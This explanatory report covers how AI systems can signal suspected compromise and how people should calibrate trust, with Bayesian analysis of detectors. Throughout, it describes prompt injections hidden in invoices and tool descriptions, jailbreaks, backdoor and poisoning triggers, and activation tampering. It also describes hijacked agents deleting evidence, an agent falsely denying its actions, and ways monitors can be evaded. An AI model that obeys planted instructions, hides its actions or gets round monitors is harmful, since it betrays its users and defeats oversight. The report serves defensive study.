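# How AI Systems Should Signal a Suspected Compromise, and How People Should Adjust Their Trust

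## Compromise, trust and reliance

An AI system is compromised when someone without authority has changed what it does, knows or reports. The cause may be a sentence hidden in a web page, a user who has found wording that defeats the system's rules, or an intruder who has altered the model's files. People who depend on the system often cannot see this, so they need a compromise signal. A compromise signal is anything observable that points to a suspected compromise, such as a message, a label, a pause, a refusal or a handover of control to a human. What should the system show when there is reason to suspect a compromise, and what should a person conclude from that signal or its absence?

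Few researchers have tested warnings about compromised AI on the people who would have to act on them. Much of the evidence concerns other machines, such as autopilots, ship navigation systems and process-plant controllers. The standard accounts of trust also predate today's AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that use tools such as email and web search to carry out tasks.

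### A mail assistant and three ways to compromise it

Suppose an employee has an AI assistant that can read her inbox, search the company's shared folders and send mail. She asks it to summarise the overnight messages and answer anything routine. One message looks like a supplier's invoice, but below the visible text, in white letters too small to see, someone has written instructions to find the contracts folder and forward its contents to an outside address. The assistant's language model receives her request and the message as one run of text, with nothing that reliably marks which instructions it should follow. It follows the hidden ones and starts forwarding the files. The summary she sees lists eleven messages, one invoice and two rescheduled meetings, but doesn't mention the forwarding.

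She is the user, who gives the assistant its tasks. Her employer is the operator, who deploys the assistant and answers for it.

Attackers already send phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. The security company Barracuda found such emails, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that another firm, Sublime Security, observed on 22 October 2026. The messages typically went to financial controllers, carried invoices for about $88,000 and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. The attackers hid an instruction in white text one pixel high and wrote it in special Unicode characters to conceal it further. A controller who opened the message saw an ordinary fraud attempt, but an email agent could also read the hidden instruction.

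The attack on the employee's assistant is a prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI system reads and the system follows them. According to an OECD summary, the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists direct and indirect injection separately; planted text is the indirect kind. The victims are the employee and her employer, whose contracts are being sent outside the company. She has done nothing wrong and could stop the transfer, so a warning should reach her. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls the agent the first victim, which the attacker then turns on its own user. The paper points out that people wonder whether a stranger's email is safe, but when they have delegated a task, they mostly want to know whether it is done. Few participants in its experiment noticed anything wrong.

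The employee could also cause a compromise herself, without a hostile invoice, by typing a long role-play prompt that gets the assistant to open salary files its rules tell it to withhold. This is a jailbreak, a prompt a user writes or copies to get a model to break its own rules. The victims here are the operator and the colleagues whose salaries she is reading. The warning should go to the operator, because the employee already knows what she did and a warning on her screen would show her which wording sets off the detector. Some people paste in a jailbreak they found online without understanding what it does, and a warning could help them, but a system cannot assume that its user is one of them.

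Tampering is an unauthorised change to a system's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), memory, settings, tools or sensor data. For example, an intruder might change the mail assistant's settings so that it copies every outgoing message to an outside account. The attacker is then outside the conversation, and the user and operator are both victims. If the damage is in the weights, the model's developer may be the only one who can repair it.

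Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, divide attacks on the model itself into sabotage, which makes it worse at its work, and subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. Subversion often takes the form of a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears. They cite a finding by Anthropic researchers that 250 malicious training documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Attackers can also manipulate an agent through its tools. In one of the scenarios that Li and colleagues built, the attack altered only the written description of a travel-booking tool. The agent followed instructions in the description to inflate a competitor's price, then gave the user a well-reasoned recommendation for the wrong vendor.

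These kinds of compromise overlap. Li and colleagues class their mail scenario as an attack on memory, because the malicious email manipulates the agent's stored state. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that were used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and this tampering let users jailbreak the model. How long the change lasts matters a good deal to someone deciding what to trust. An injection that affected only the current conversation ends with it, but one that wrote something into memory will still affect the agent next week, even after the employee has deleted the invoice.

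### Trust is an attitude, reliance is what people do

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed several decades of research on how people work with machines. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system act, or accepting its output, without checking. Beliefs about the machine shape trust, and trust shapes what a person intends to do, but circumstances often prevent them from acting on that intention. For example, an employee with two hundred unread messages and a meeting in ten minutes may distrust her assistant and still let it answer the mail. A warning can therefore lower someone's trust without reducing their reliance.

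Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the usual terms for relying on automation too much or too little. Misuse is overreliance, which shows up as poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. They attribute much disuse to false alarms, and many of those false alarms to designers who set the threshold without considering the base rate, which is how often the condition occurs.

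The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is a standard example of too much trust. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew did not intervene as the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. As an example of too little trust, Lee and See cite the paper mills that Shoshana Zuboff studied in the 1980s, where some workers rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. One plant worker told Zuboff that they used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire, and felt uncomfortable away from those sights and smells. Automation had removed the evidence on which the worker's trust was based. Too little trust can also contribute to accidents. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) give the example of a train accident in Baltimore, to which operators' under-trust of their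 control systems contributed.

Both cases lack calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See add two refinements that matter for compromise. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability; when it is poor, a large drop in the machine's trustworthiness produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is how well trust distinguishes between parts of the system and between one time and another. The employee might reasonably keep trusting her assistant to sort newsletters but stop trusting it to send attachments. Her trust also needs to change at the right moment, because the assistant was sound until it was hijacked at 9:00.

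People adjust their trust gradually. In experiments with simulated plants whose controllers developed faults, Lee and Moray found that trust roughly follows a first-order differential equation, with the largest change coming immediately and the rest following an exponential curve over time. Their time-series model accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in how people relied on the automation. Participants could see the plant's performance decline. The lag is probably longer when there is no visible decline, though these experiments did not test that.

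Research on alarms also distinguishes compliance from reliance, a distinction Lee and See take from work by Joachim Meyer. Compliance is doing what an alarm calls for when it sounds. Reliance here means carrying on because no alarm has sounded. If the mail assistant halts with a notice that a message contains hidden instructions, and the employee opens the message to look, she complies. If no notice appears and she leaves the assistant to send replies all afternoon, she relies. Someone can be good at one and bad at the other. Meyer found that people behaved more cautiously with devices that announce a hazard than with devices that confirm all is well.

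### Ability, and whose interests it serves

The hijacked mail assistant works well, a peculiarity not yet covered here. It searched the right folders, picked out the contracts and addressed the mail correctly.

A better tool for this comes from management research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. This definition is closer to action than Lee and See's, which treats trust as an attitude. In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model, how trustworthy someone appears depends on ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means skill in a particular domain, so a brilliant analyst may still be the wrong person to telephone an important customer. Benevolence is how much the other party wants to do good to the person trusting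 them, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means adhering to principles that the person trusting them finds acceptable.

Someone can have some of these without the others. Mayer and his co-authors imagine a potential mentor who is highly skilled and has a spotless reputation but no particular attachment to the junior employee. The junior would hesitate to confess a mistake to this mentor. Predictability isn't enough for trust either. If a boss always punishes whoever brings bad news, employees can predict the punishment and so keep bad news to themselves.

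Applied to the mail assistant, the model separates judgements about the assistant's ability from judgements about whom it serves, which people easily confuse. Garbled summaries and wrong dates are evidence about ability. Their absence is also evidence about ability, but it is almost no evidence about whom the assistant serves, because an attacker had no reason to degrade the output. A user who checks only the quality of the output could therefore miss the compromise.

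An obvious objection is that software has no goodwill to lose. Mayer and colleagues limit their definition of trust to parties whom people perceive as acting with volition, and Lee and See say that automation lacks intentionality. Lee and See therefore replace the three human qualities with performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A machine has no intentions, but its designers built it for a purpose, and in ordinary use it is sensible to trust it on that ground. In experiments by Muir and Moray, people who had read a description of what the automation was for began with a high level of this kind of trust. After a compromise, the description is still an accurate account of what the designers wanted, but somebody else's wishes now govern what the machine does.

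Mayer and colleagues also point out that people can cooperate with someone they do not trust if outside controls limit the damage. An assistant that needs a human's approval to send anything out of the company requires much less trust than one that does not.

### Why an attack differs from a fault

The research that Lee and See reviewed is overwhelmingly about faults, which cause errors without intent. A defective mail assistant might send one file in a thousand to a wrong address, and most of those files would be useless to whoever received them. An attacker who hijacks the assistant can make it send contracts to someone who wants them. Because the attacker chooses the errors for the harm they do, the damage can increase greatly while the error rate barely changes. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical coding agent that adds subtle security holes to its work at a rate low enough to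 pass for the usual flaws in AI-written software, so counting its mistakes would not expose it.

People also adapt to faults in ways that don't work against an attack. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results hurts trust more than a large constant error does, and that people will go on relying on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. They learn how it fails and work around it, but an attacker can change how it fails. Ten thousand messages handled without error are good evidence that an assistant will handle similar messages well, but not that it will resist text written to hijack it, if none of them contained such text. Testing before release has the same limit. Banerjee and Aarne describe backdoors that need two triggers at once, such as an American codebase and the name of a particular company, so that the behaviour never appears in the developer's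 own trials. A record of withstanding deliberate attacks is some evidence that a system will withstand another, though weaker evidence if the attacker has a new method.

When one controller in a simulated plant failed, people kept trusting similar controllers that worked independently of it. That is good calibration for faults, but the same habit can mislead people after a compromise. An intruder who has the mail assistant's password may also have access to the calendar and the shared drive, so people ought to distrust everything the intruder may be able to reach.

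An attacker can also make a compromised system hide the evidence. Faults can go unnoticed too, as one did on the *Royal Majesty*, but a broken navigation system does not conceal its own failure. The mail agent in the experiment by Li and colleagues replied to the attacker with private information and then deleted the evidence. Concealment does not always work. Banerjee and Aarne expect performance monitoring to reveal crude sabotage, and standard evaluations to reveal blatant political bias. When it does work, people's trust makes the compromise harder to notice, because they check automation less often when they trust it highly, and their trust can keep growing despite occasional failures. The employee, for example, learns what her assistant did mainly from the summary on her screen, which the assistant wrote while it was forwarding the files. Seeing no sign of trouble is therefore weaker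 evidence of safety against an attacker than against a fault. How much weaker depends on how often attacks occur and how many of them a detector catches.

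## Who can report that a system is compromised

Four sources could alert the employee that the mail assistant has been hijacked. The assistant's model might detect and report the problem. A separate program that reads the same messages might flag it. The platform the assistant runs on might find an altered file or an unexplained outgoing email. If none of these catches the problem, someone outside the company, perhaps a supplier who has received a strange message, might call. Each source catches only some compromises, and an attacker can forge or suppress warnings from some sources more easily than from others.

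### Stuxnet and independent channels

In 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet got into an Iranian nuclear facility and took control of its centrifuges. It also made the control-room displays show operators readings that mimicked normal operation. Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019), in *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, call this forgery crucial, because such an attack succeeds only if the operators see no need to intervene. A second screen fed by the same control system would not have helped. The operators needed an independent channel, a route for warnings that the suspected component cannot alter or block. Nuclear plants often have one in their analog displays and in the gauges out in the plant.

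Adams and colleagues ran a small pilot on a full-scale simulator at Idaho National Laboratory. Two licensed operators dealt with leaks of reactor coolant, and in some runs the indicators falsely showed normal conditions. The crew kept the core cooled every time, with help from automatic safety systems. They noticed that some readings did not fit what they had just done to the plant, and after one run they joked that it could be a cyber-attack. The researchers had told them to treat every indicator as digital, so they had no analog gauge to check against, and the contradictions made them suspicious. One crew is far too little evidence that operators can detect forged displays, but the pilot suggests that an attacker who forges one reading has to keep it consistent with everything else the operator can see.

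The user of a mail assistant may see only the assistant's window, but the company's mail server keeps its own log of sent messages. That log is an independent channel as long as the assistant has no permission to edit it.

### What a system's word about itself is worth

Suppose the employee asks the assistant whether anyone has tampered with it, and it answers that everything is normal. A sound assistant would say this, but a hijacked one probably would too, either because the attacker's instructions call for a reassuring reply or because the model processed the planted text as an ordinary request. If both give the same answer, it can't help her tell them apart. Denials can be false even without an attacker. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent had falsely denied what it had done, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

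A system's report that it has been compromised can be stronger evidence than its denial. A sound system should rarely report a hijacking, and most attackers have good reason to prevent such a report, so when one appears, a real problem is more likely. The report isn't proof, because some attackers want to raise an alarm. A rival who wants the employee to switch off a useful assistant can plant text that makes it announce a compromise, and a thief can make it print a warning with a link to a fake login page. The employee should check the warning through another channel and follow none of the instructions in it.

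How far people should trust a model's admission that it is compromised depends on how often uncompromised models make one by mistake. If a model misses many attacks, the lack of an admission offers little reassurance. Researchers measured both error rates in 2025 and 2026.

### Tampering with a model's text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and reads its own output back before choosing the next. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) interfered with this process in 19 open models by replacing "the", whenever a model wrote it, with an unrelated word such as "scarf" or "canoe". Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of replies mentioned that a word was out of place. Fewer than 0.1% stated that a substitution had occurred. Replies that mentioned the odd word tended to attribute it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. One reply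 claimed that the model had inserted the word to be playful. A user who read that would know something odd had happened but would be misled about the cause.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an attacker can tamper with these steps too. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, edited the steps of four open models, sometimes deleting the whole second half. When the prompt did not mention possible edits, the models detected them no better than chance. With a warning they did modestly better, though often not by a statistically significant margin. When told that one step had changed and asked which, the models located an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but a competent attacker would not insert something irrelevant. They found paraphrased or missing steps only a few percent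 of the time.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 raised fewer false alarms. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on low-stakes choices, such as indie games or blockbusters, for which its answer stayed the same through seven rewordings. The researchers inserted text favouring the opposite choice into its reasoning, its answer or an earlier turn, then asked whether all the text on its side of the conversation was its own. It detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and raised no false alarms on untouched text. With the most helpful prompting, it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

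In about a quarter of the trials with altered reasoning or an altered earlier turn, the model returned to its original preference but still answered that the inserted text was its own. In a real attack, the user would have been safe but unaware of the attempt.

The zero false-alarm rate did not carry over to longer, more realistic transcripts. When Wang and colleagues asked the later Claude Opus 4.6 about coding sessions, it disowned nearly all of them, including most of the successful ones it had produced. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 88% of transcripts in which someone had inserted serious misconduct, but the researchers had no genuine misconduct by the same model for comparison. Some of the apparent skill came from hidden formatting tags left behind by the test software. Operators who use such reports therefore need to measure false alarms on the system's actual work.

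### Tampering with a model's internal states

As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations, and someone with access to the running model can change them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect such changes. Lindsey recorded the activations for a word such as "bread", subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference back while the model answered a question. The prompt explained that researchers might inject a thought this way and asked whether the model detected one. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported an injected thought.

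The explanation in the prompt made a large difference. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the model answered yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one, and only 2 of 50 replies looked like real detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a follow-up on open models, found the same pattern, with fewer hits and more false alarms when the question came without an explanation. This matters because people using an assistant for everyday work will not explain activation injection to it first.

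Training changes the rates as well. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the open model Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections with no false alarms. Removing the internal pattern that leads the model to refuse requests raised detection to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. An operator would be unlikely to deploy a model without refusals, but a small trained addition to Gemma also raised detection, by 75 percentage points, without increasing false alarms. Untrained base models, which have learned only to continue text, reported injections about as often without an injection as with one.

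Small open models that report an injection may not really be detecting it. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that an injection pushed such models towards "yes" just as strongly on a factual question whose answer was no. Lindsey ran a similar control on Claude Opus 4.1 and found no general lean towards agreement. Even real detection may be vague. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), two larger open models gave no false alarms in 30 and 50 trials without an injection, but they often reported an injection and then named the wrong concept. That would be tolerable in a warning, since a person can investigate without knowing exactly what changed.

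A model may also fail to report evidence that is present inside it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an injected "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour and that researchers could still read from its activations as it formed its answer. With one exception, an excess of 2.2 percentage points, the model reported the state no more often than matched controls did.

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) tried to train models to detect injections. Their best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, went from detecting 7.9% of injections to 95.5%, with no false alarms on clean inputs. But the models learned to detect a particular family of patterns. In tests on another model, Gemma 2 9B, detection fell to 9% or less for patterns computed by methods that pointed in unfamiliar directions, which an attacker could use. Detection also did not protect the trained models, which were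 easier to push into wrong answers than the originals. Even with nothing injected, Qwen 2.5 32B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% before training to 23% after.

Tampering with the weights changes the model that would have to report it. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, planted backdoors in two small open models. One of them dropped its safety rules whenever a prompt contained the word "SUDO". When the researchers asked the models to name their triggers, both scored zero. Further training that rewarded a model for guessing working triggers did produce correct answers, but the defender had to know in advance what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

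An attacker with this much access can also silence or falsify the model's report. Lindsey forced Claude to output an out-of-place word and asked about it in the next turn. Claude normally called the word an accident, but when Lindsey had injected the matching concept beforehand, it said the word was intended and gave a reason. In *TrustMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) altered the activations that govern how readily a model relies on claims it cannot verify. In their example, an agent read bank records that contained a planted payment instruction. It noticed and refused the instruction when the researchers reduced this reliance, but sent the money when they increased it.

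Newer models have since replaced the ones in these experiments, and the most capable models in Lindsey's tests did best, so detection rates may well have improved. Even so, when a model reports nothing, its user has very little reason to be confident that nobody has tampered with it, because most of the models missed most of the tampering unless researchers had warned them or trained them to detect it.

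### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to get models to admit more often that they broke instructions. After the model answers, the operator's side prompts it for a second output, the confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it did, and notes any doubts. During training, a separate reward depends only on the confession's honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a task loses no reward by admitting it.

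OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke its instructions and did not confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, so the share of misconduct that went unreported is higher. If the model had misbehaved in half the cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of its misconduct. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that when the model had not misbehaved, it usually either correctly reported good behaviour or did not raise the subject, even before the training.

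Most of the missed cases involved confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model made a mistake it did not recognize. Prompt injection could easily cause such a miss. If the mail assistant treats the hidden text in the invoice as a genuine instruction, its confession may list "forward the contracts folder" as an objective and mark it as fulfilled. The list could still alert the employee, who never asked for that, but only if she reads it and the hijacked model writes it honestly. The confession comes from the same weights as the answer, so an intruder who alters the weights can alter both. Barak and colleagues add that a model may confess honestly when asked about specific problems but leave out those nobody thought to ask about.

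### A separate monitor

A monitor is a second program that reads what goes into the model and what comes out, including its requests to use tools. It may be a classifier, trained only to label text as suspicious or harmless, or another language model. It could flag the white text in the invoice before the assistant reads it, or the transfer of contracts afterwards. It is also well suited to reporting jailbreaks, because it can alert the operator without alerting the user.

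Experiments on self-report give some support to using outside monitors. The models tested by Napa and colleagues were about as good at detecting edits in another model's reasoning as in their own, so a second model that reads the same steps may detect tampering about as well as the model itself. Monitors can also use evidence that does not appear in the reply. In Cetoli's tests of 19 models, the words that followed a substitution were less predictable on average, by the model's own probabilities, than words in an unaltered answer. This held even for models that mentioned the substitution in only 1% of replies. A program that watched those probabilities might have raised an alarm, though Cetoli did not test how often it would raise false ones. Replacing "the" with "scarf" is also a crude attack, and a fluent malicious sentence might barely change the probabilities.

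A monitor mostly catches what its makers prepared it for. Once Shen and colleagues had recovered a backdoor's trigger, they could filter incoming prompts for it with an average accuracy of 95.6%, but this method can't filter for a trigger that nobody has recovered. Monitors can also miss sabotage that occurs at a low rate.

An attacker who wants to suppress a monitor's warning has to defeat a second system, which is harder than controlling one, but not always much harder. If the monitor is a language model, it reads the same hostile text as the agent, and that text can contain instructions for both. If both come from the same developer, they may share a backdoor. And if the agent can change the monitor's settings, so can anyone who hijacks the agent. An operator can reduce these risks by choosing a monitor from a different developer and denying the agent access to the monitor's settings.

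### What an integrity check proves

The platform, meaning the hardware and software around the model, can check whether anyone has altered the system's files. The developer runs each file through a hash function, which produces a short string that almost certainly changes if any part of the file changes. The developer then signs this string with a secret key. Before loading the file, the platform computes the string again and checks it against the signature. A match shows that the file is the one the developer signed, provided nobody has stolen the key or tampered with the checking software.

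A signature check detects an intruder who replaces the weights on the company's server, or one who edits the assistant's settings if the operator has included them in the check. An assistant's memory is harder to check because it is supposed to change every day, so no developer can sign its contents in advance.

A match does not show that the input is harmless. When the poisoned invoice arrives, the assistant's files are all exactly as the developer released them, so the assistant passes the check even though it follows the invoice's hidden text. A jailbroken model passes for the same reason, as does an aircraft's navigation receiver that is processing forged satellite positions.

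A match also doesn't show that what the developer signed was sound. Banerjee and Aarne point out that security tools can flag modified code, but poisoned training data becomes part of what the model has learned and leaves no such mark. A model poisoned before it was signed will therefore pass the check with its backdoor intact. For this reason, Banerjee and Aarne also recommend auditable records of which data went into a model and where it came from. An accurate label for a successful check would be "software unaltered". A green tick marked "secure" would lead the employee to expect protection from hostile emails, which the check does not provide.

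The platform must also show its warnings somewhere the attacker cannot draw. A web page controls everything within its own area, so a fraudulent page can display a padlock or imitate an entire browser window with a bank's real address at the top. It cannot ordinarily change the browser's actual address bar, but the imitation can still fool users who look at it instead. The conversation panel of an AI assistant has the same weakness. Hidden text in an email could make the model print "Security scan complete, no threats found" beside a convincing tick. The operator can put the genuine status in a strip outside the conversation that only the platform can write to. Users then have to learn that a tick inside the conversation is not evidence that the system is safe.

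### Warnings from outside

People outside the company see consequences that the user and operator may miss. A supplier receives contracts it never requested, or a bank notices payments to an unfamiliar account. A security company that handles mail for many customers can find the same hidden text in hundreds of inboxes, while each recipient would see only one odd invoice. Sometimes the outsider who reports the compromise is the attacker, as when Pliny the Liberator co-wrote the published account of how planted text had compromised DeepSeek R1.

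Such warnings tend to come late, because they depend on someone noticing the consequences of the compromise. In Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical case of the backdoored coding agent, researchers at its developer discover the compromise only after nine months. By then, banks and government agencies can no longer tell which of their recent software is safe. Banerjee and Aarne propose a centre where AI developers and US security agencies would share information about threats, so that a warning from one victim could reach the others.

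Outside warnings are easy to forge, since anyone can send an email that claims to come from the developer's security team. The employee should check by calling a number she already has. Outside warnings are also easy to suppress if they arrive through the compromised system. If a supplier emails her to say that something is wrong, the hijacked assistant reads the message first and can delete it before she sees it, so the supplier would do better to telephone.

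## How far an alarm, or silence, should change trust

Suppose the employee's company runs a detector over everything her mail assistant reads. To decide how much less to trust the assistant when the detector flags a message, and how much to trust it when the detector flags nothing, she needs both the detector's error rates and the base rate of compromise. Bayes' rule combines the two.

### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

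Suppose one task in 1,000 involves an attack, and the detector catches 90% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of safe tasks. Out of 100,000 tasks, 100 involve an attack, and the detector flags 90 of those. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 safe tasks. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are real, so the chance of an attack after an alarm is about 8.3%. The detector stays silent on the other 98,911 tasks, including the ten attacks it missed, so the chance of an attack after silence is about 0.01%.

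Bayes' rule gives the same answers directly. The vertical bar means "given":

P(attack | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.083

P(attack | silence) = (0.001 × 0.1) / (0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0001

The numerator of each fraction is the chance that an attack occurs and produces that signal. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the task is safe and produces the same signal.

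Odds are often easier to work with. Before any signal, the odds of an attack are 1 to 999. An alarm is 90 times as likely during an attack as during a safe task (90% against 1%), so it multiplies the odds by 90, giving 90 to 999. Silence is about a tenth as likely during an attack (10% against 99%), so it divides the odds by about ten. After an alarm, the employee should consider an attack about 80 times as likely as before, but still expect to find nothing wrong.

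Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this arithmetic to programs that search computer logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised false alarms on 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about 66% of its alarms would be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. The catch rate matters much less. Lowering it from 100% to 70%, at the lower false-alarm rate, reduces the share of real alarms from about 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed intrusions do. The traffic figures were assumptions, but the conclusion holds wherever attacks are rare.

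Axelsson saw little cause for concern when a detector raises no alarm. Intrusions are so rare that when there is no alarm, there is almost always no intrusion, whatever share of intrusions the detector catches. This is limited reassurance, because assuming the system is safe would almost always be right even without a detector.

The base rate is usually uncertain, and it greatly affects the share of alarms that are real. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives an example of a defence with the same 90% and 1% rates. If one interaction in 100 is an attack, 47.6% of its alarms are real. The paper recommends calculating this share for a range of plausible base rates, and notes that checking only high-value decisions can raise the effective base rate. For example, the employee's company could run the detector only when the assistant is about to send a file to an outside address.

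Some evidence from real traffic suggests that low precision is realistic. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected web pages that a deployed browser agent had read over about a year. They combined some 603,000 pages that a classifier had flagged with pages that matched lists of suspicious phrases, which left about 1.09 million after they removed duplicates. Three AI models voted twice on each page, and at least four of the six votes confirmed an injection on only 5.3% of the pages. That figure is close to the 8.3% in the example, but it is not the precision of either method, because the collection mixes classifier alarms with cruder phrase matches.

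### What a second check adds

An 8.3% chance of attack is a good reason to look further. Suppose a second check sounds on 80% of attacks and 4% of safe tasks. If it sounds, the odds of an attack rise 20-fold, from 90:999 to 1,800:999, which raises the chance from 8.3% to about 64%. If it stays silent, the chance falls to about 1.8%.

This multiplication is valid only if the two checks err independently. A security newsletter that quotes typical attack phrases could set off two text classifiers for the same reason, and the second alarm would add almost no evidence. The mail server's log of sent messages is a better second check, because the newsletter wouldn't cause the log to show contracts sent to a stranger.

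A separate copy of the assistant's model can also help, even if the attack fooled the first copy. Chen and colleagues had fifteen models carry out tasks on pages containing injections, and separately asked the same models to classify the pages. In 74% of cases where a model followed an injection, it flagged the same page as an attack when asked to classify it.

Comparison with trusted reference material also works well. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler tested 26 models on a site that imitated a cryptocurrency service. Two models judged the fake site legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with, but none did when the testers supplied the genuine site. The employee can likewise check the invoice's bank details against those already in the company's records.

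### When stopping pays

Whether to stop the assistant depends on the stakes as well as the probability. Let p be the chance of an attack, H the harm that stopping prevents if there is one, and C the cost of stopping needlessly. Stopping pays when its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or H / C > (1 − p) / p

After one alarm, the right-hand side is 999 / 90, so stopping is worthwhile if the harm prevented is more than about 11 times the loss from a needless stop. If a needless stop wastes ten minutes of the employee's time, stopping is worthwhile when the damage from an attack would take, on average, more than about two hours to repair. An attack on an assistant that can send contracts outside the company would easily do that much damage, but an attack on one that only sorts newsletters might not. If the second check also sounds, the ratio falls to about 0.55,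 and stopping is worthwhile even if the harm prevented is somewhat smaller than the loss from a needless stop.

The same rule applies to silence, where the ratio is about 9,900. That is high enough to carry on with most tasks, but some actions could do more than 9,900 times as much harm as a short pause. A payment of several million dollars is probably one of them, so it is worth confirming by phone even when no alarm has sounded. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* similarly argues that more false alarms can be worth tolerating when the response is to phone back before a large transfer than when it is to block everyday calls.

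Acting on every alarm can be expensive, and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a middle course, waiting-time policies for responding to a detector's signals. In the mail example, the assistant could hold a suspicious outgoing message while the second check runs. C is then the loss from a short delay, so a smaller harm is enough to justify holding the message.

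### What current detectors achieve

The detector in the example is better than most real ones. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors on the output of an agent's tools, such as emails, calendar entries and database records. At default settings, the detectors' false-alarm rates on harmless outputs ranged from zero to over 90%. One detector, PIGuard, gave its top attack score to a message confirming a password update.

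Liu then adjusted each detector to give false alarms on 1% of safe outputs. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks, the best detector, Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of the injections and the worst caught 0.5%. PIGuard caught 2.1%, although it had caught 95.1% on another benchmark, which had supplied over a thousand of PIGuard's training examples. Detectors with high false-alarm rates on one set of agent tasks tended to have them on another, but catch rates did not carry over reliably. An operator can measure false alarms on its own ordinary mail, but a detector's published catch rate may be a poor guide to how many of the operator's attacks it will catch.

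These rates apply to single outputs, and one task may involve many. If the mail assistant reads ten messages per task, and the detector wrongly flags each safe message with an independent 1% chance, it will give a false alarm on 9.6% of safe tasks. Even if it still catches 90% of attacks, the chance that an alarm reflects a real attack is then less than 1%. In Liu's tests, a detector that flagged 30.1% of harmless outputs would have stopped 69.1% of tasks.

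Test sets often make a detector's alarms look more reliable than they would be in use, because they contain so many attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven published evaluations in which attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. They then trained detectors on records of agents' tool use. One detector ranked a random attack above a random safe session 88% of the time. It would still give about 12 false alarms for every real one if 2% of sessions contained attacks, and only 0.4% of its alarms would be real if 0.1% of sessions did.

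Abbasi and colleagues also tested Meta's AlignmentCheck, a monitor that uses a language model to check whether each action serves the user's request. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88.3% of hijacked AgentDojo sessions and 3.8% of safe ones. On a second benchmark, it flagged 31.3% of safe sessions.

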